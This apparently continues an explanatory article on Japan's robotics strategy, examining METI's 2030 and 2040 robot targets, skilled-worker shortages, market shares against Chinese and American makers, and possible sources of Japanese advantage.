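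The roadmap's target for factories that make many products in small batches is 160,000 robots in 2030 and 2.21 million in 2040, which requires growth of 30% a year. The 2040 target is about two robots for each of the 1.12 million missing factory workers, so each robot would need to do half a person's job. The best models in Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking test took about seven times as long as a person steering the same arm. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do just under three hours of the person's work, or about a third of a shift. Robots will probably be much faster by 2040, so speed may matter less than whether companies can install so many.

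Installing robots takes skilled people, and METI estimates that they would be the scarcest workers of all. Japan would need 7.8 million people who can put AI and robots to use, such as mechanical engineers and software specialists, but would have only 4.4 million, up from 2.4 million in 2022. Robots may therefore replace a shortage of welders with a shortage of people who can set up welding robots. Robot-control policies that need fewer demonstrations would help, as would the ready-made packages that Fanuc is preparing for small companies.

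### How large is Japan's share of the robot market?

Officials often say that Japan has about 70% of the market for industrial robots. METI published a more detailed breakdown for 2022 by maker nationality. The last column combines the two markets, weighted by size.

| Makers from | Industrial robots (0.8 trillion yen) | Service robots, including drones (2.8 trillion yen) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
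| Japan | 65.9% | 11.7% | 24% |
| China | 15.1% | 33.3% | 29% |
| United States | 0.5% | 35.5% | 28% |
| Europe | 16.1% | 15.2% | 15% |

Service robots work outside manufacturing, in places such as warehouses, hospitals and shops. Because this market is much larger, Japan was only third overall.

The *AI Robotics Strategy* still puts Japan's share of industrial robots at about 70% in 2024, but this can't be a share of the number of robots. Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots that year, and 57% of those came from Chinese makers. Chinese makers' domestic sales were therefore about 31% of the world total (0.54 × 0.57 ≈ 0.31), which leaves 69% for all other sales, including those by European makers. The Japanese figure is presumably a share of sales by value, and it may cover a narrower group of products.

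Japanese makers have the most to lose in China. Chinese companies had 55% of their home market in 2025, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports. Their share over the previous decade was about 28%, according to I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*. If it had stayed at 28%, foreign makers would have sold about 255,000 robots in China in 2025 instead of 159,000. The difference of 96,000 is more than two and a half times as many robots as Japan installed.

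However, 55% is slightly less than the year before. Installations of foreign suppliers' robots in China grew by 27% in 2025, compared with 15% for Chinese suppliers' robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers installed 38% more robots, and the metal and machinery industry installed 44% more. The IFR sees little chance of a major recovery in Japan soon, but it expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, so Japanese makers could lose share in China and still sell more robots there.

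### What does the 2040 goal require?

The government wants just over 30% of a different market. The *AI Robotics Strategy* is mainly about "multi-purpose" robots, which can move around, adapt to different jobs and act on what they sense. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels, and many would also have arms. Fixed factory arms, such as those Fanuc makes for car plants, aren't the main target, although the same AI could improve them.

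McKinsey's 60 trillion yen forecast assumes that China keeps installing robots at a steady rate, helped by state subsidies. It also assumes that hardware gets cheaper, with robots at $40,000 each in Europe and America and $30,000 in China, according to METI. Japan's goal therefore depends partly on Chinese subsidies creating a large market, in which Chinese companies would have an advantage.

At those prices, and at METI's exchange rate of 150 yen to the dollar, sales of 20 trillion yen would mean between 3.3 and 4.4 million robots a year. Fanuc now ships a little over 100,000 a year. Fanuc and Yaskawa together sold about 625 billion yen of robots in their latest financial years, so the goal is 32 times that. To reach it by 2040, their combined robot sales would have to grow by about 28% a year for 14 years, more than three times the recent growth rate of Fanuc's robot orders.

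Much of the growth could come from new companies, or from Toyota or Honda if they chose to make robots in the volumes they make cars. Japanese companies could also gain market share by buying foreign robot makers, as SoftBank has agreed to do with ABB's robot business, but that would do more to raise Japan's reported share than to help Fanuc or Yaskawa.

### Chinese and American competitors

China's approach is to build a huge home market and drive down prices. Its factories have about 2 million industrial robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of economic growth. China still has plenty of room to grow because it has far fewer robots relative to its workforce than Japan, with a robot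 density of 166 compared with Japan's 446, according to the IFR.

The Chinese company Unitree sells a humanoid robot, the R1, for $5,900, according to METI. It is much less capable than an industrial arm and probably couldn't do a factory job for long. But at that price a university or start-up can buy several and write software for them, which could help make the R1 a standard model.

American companies rely more on capital, AI models and computing. Figure AI, which makes humanoids, raised more than 150 billion yen in September 2025 at a valuation of about 5.9 trillion yen. Mujin, one of Japan's best-funded robotics start-ups, had raised 59.6 billion yen in total. Tesla spent 4.5 billion dollars on research and development in 2024, although much of that was for cars. As a supplier, Nvidia can benefit whichever country's robots succeed.

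Japan can't outspend either group, so its strategy relies on installing robots early and learning from them. This makes sense for a country with many factories and an urgent need for workers, but Chinese companies can do the same on a larger scale.

### Where could an advantage come from?

Joining Nvidia's platform can't by itself give Fanuc or Yaskawa a lasting advantage, because ABB and KUKA also build on it, but it can remove a disadvantage. The *AI Robotics Strategy* partly blames Japan's weakness in service robots on its slow move away from machines whose hardware and software are designed together for one use. Buyers wanted cheaper robots that were assembled from standard modules and easy to install in different places. Japanese makers therefore need to open up their systems.

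Japan makes excellent motors, gears and sensors, which matter for welding and assembly robots that must repeat their movements accurately for years. Accuracy matters less for a robot that uses a camera to correct small errors as it works. Parts are also getting cheaper as electric-car makers buy them in large numbers. METI cites a case in which the price of sensors fell by about half in four years. Japan's advantage in durability may be easier to defend than its advantage in precision, since frequent breakdowns add to the cost of owning a robot.

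**Factory data.** The government hopes that decades of experience have left Japanese factories with data that competitors can't copy. But a robot programmed to repeat the same weld a million times has recorded very little about how to handle a loose bracket. Factories also store their data in different formats, and according to the strategy, someone has to label it, align the timing and remove errors before a model can learn from it. Meanwhile, China installs almost ten new robots for every one in Japan. Japan's best chance is in specialised knowledge, such as how a certain alloy behaves during machining, where a small amount of good data may be more useful than a large amount of ordinary data.

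**Service** is probably the strongest advantage in existing factories, where customers already rely on Fanuc to maintain its arms. Outside factories, Japan has much less to build on. The government concedes in its strategy that its robot plans from 2015 and 2019 didn't produce enough integrators for jobs that are hard to automate, or enough demand to keep production lines running. It now wants to be a steady early customer, buying robots for disaster response, construction and defence. That could give Japanese makers the experience they lack, provided the robots also suit private customers who could buy a cheaper Chinese model instead.
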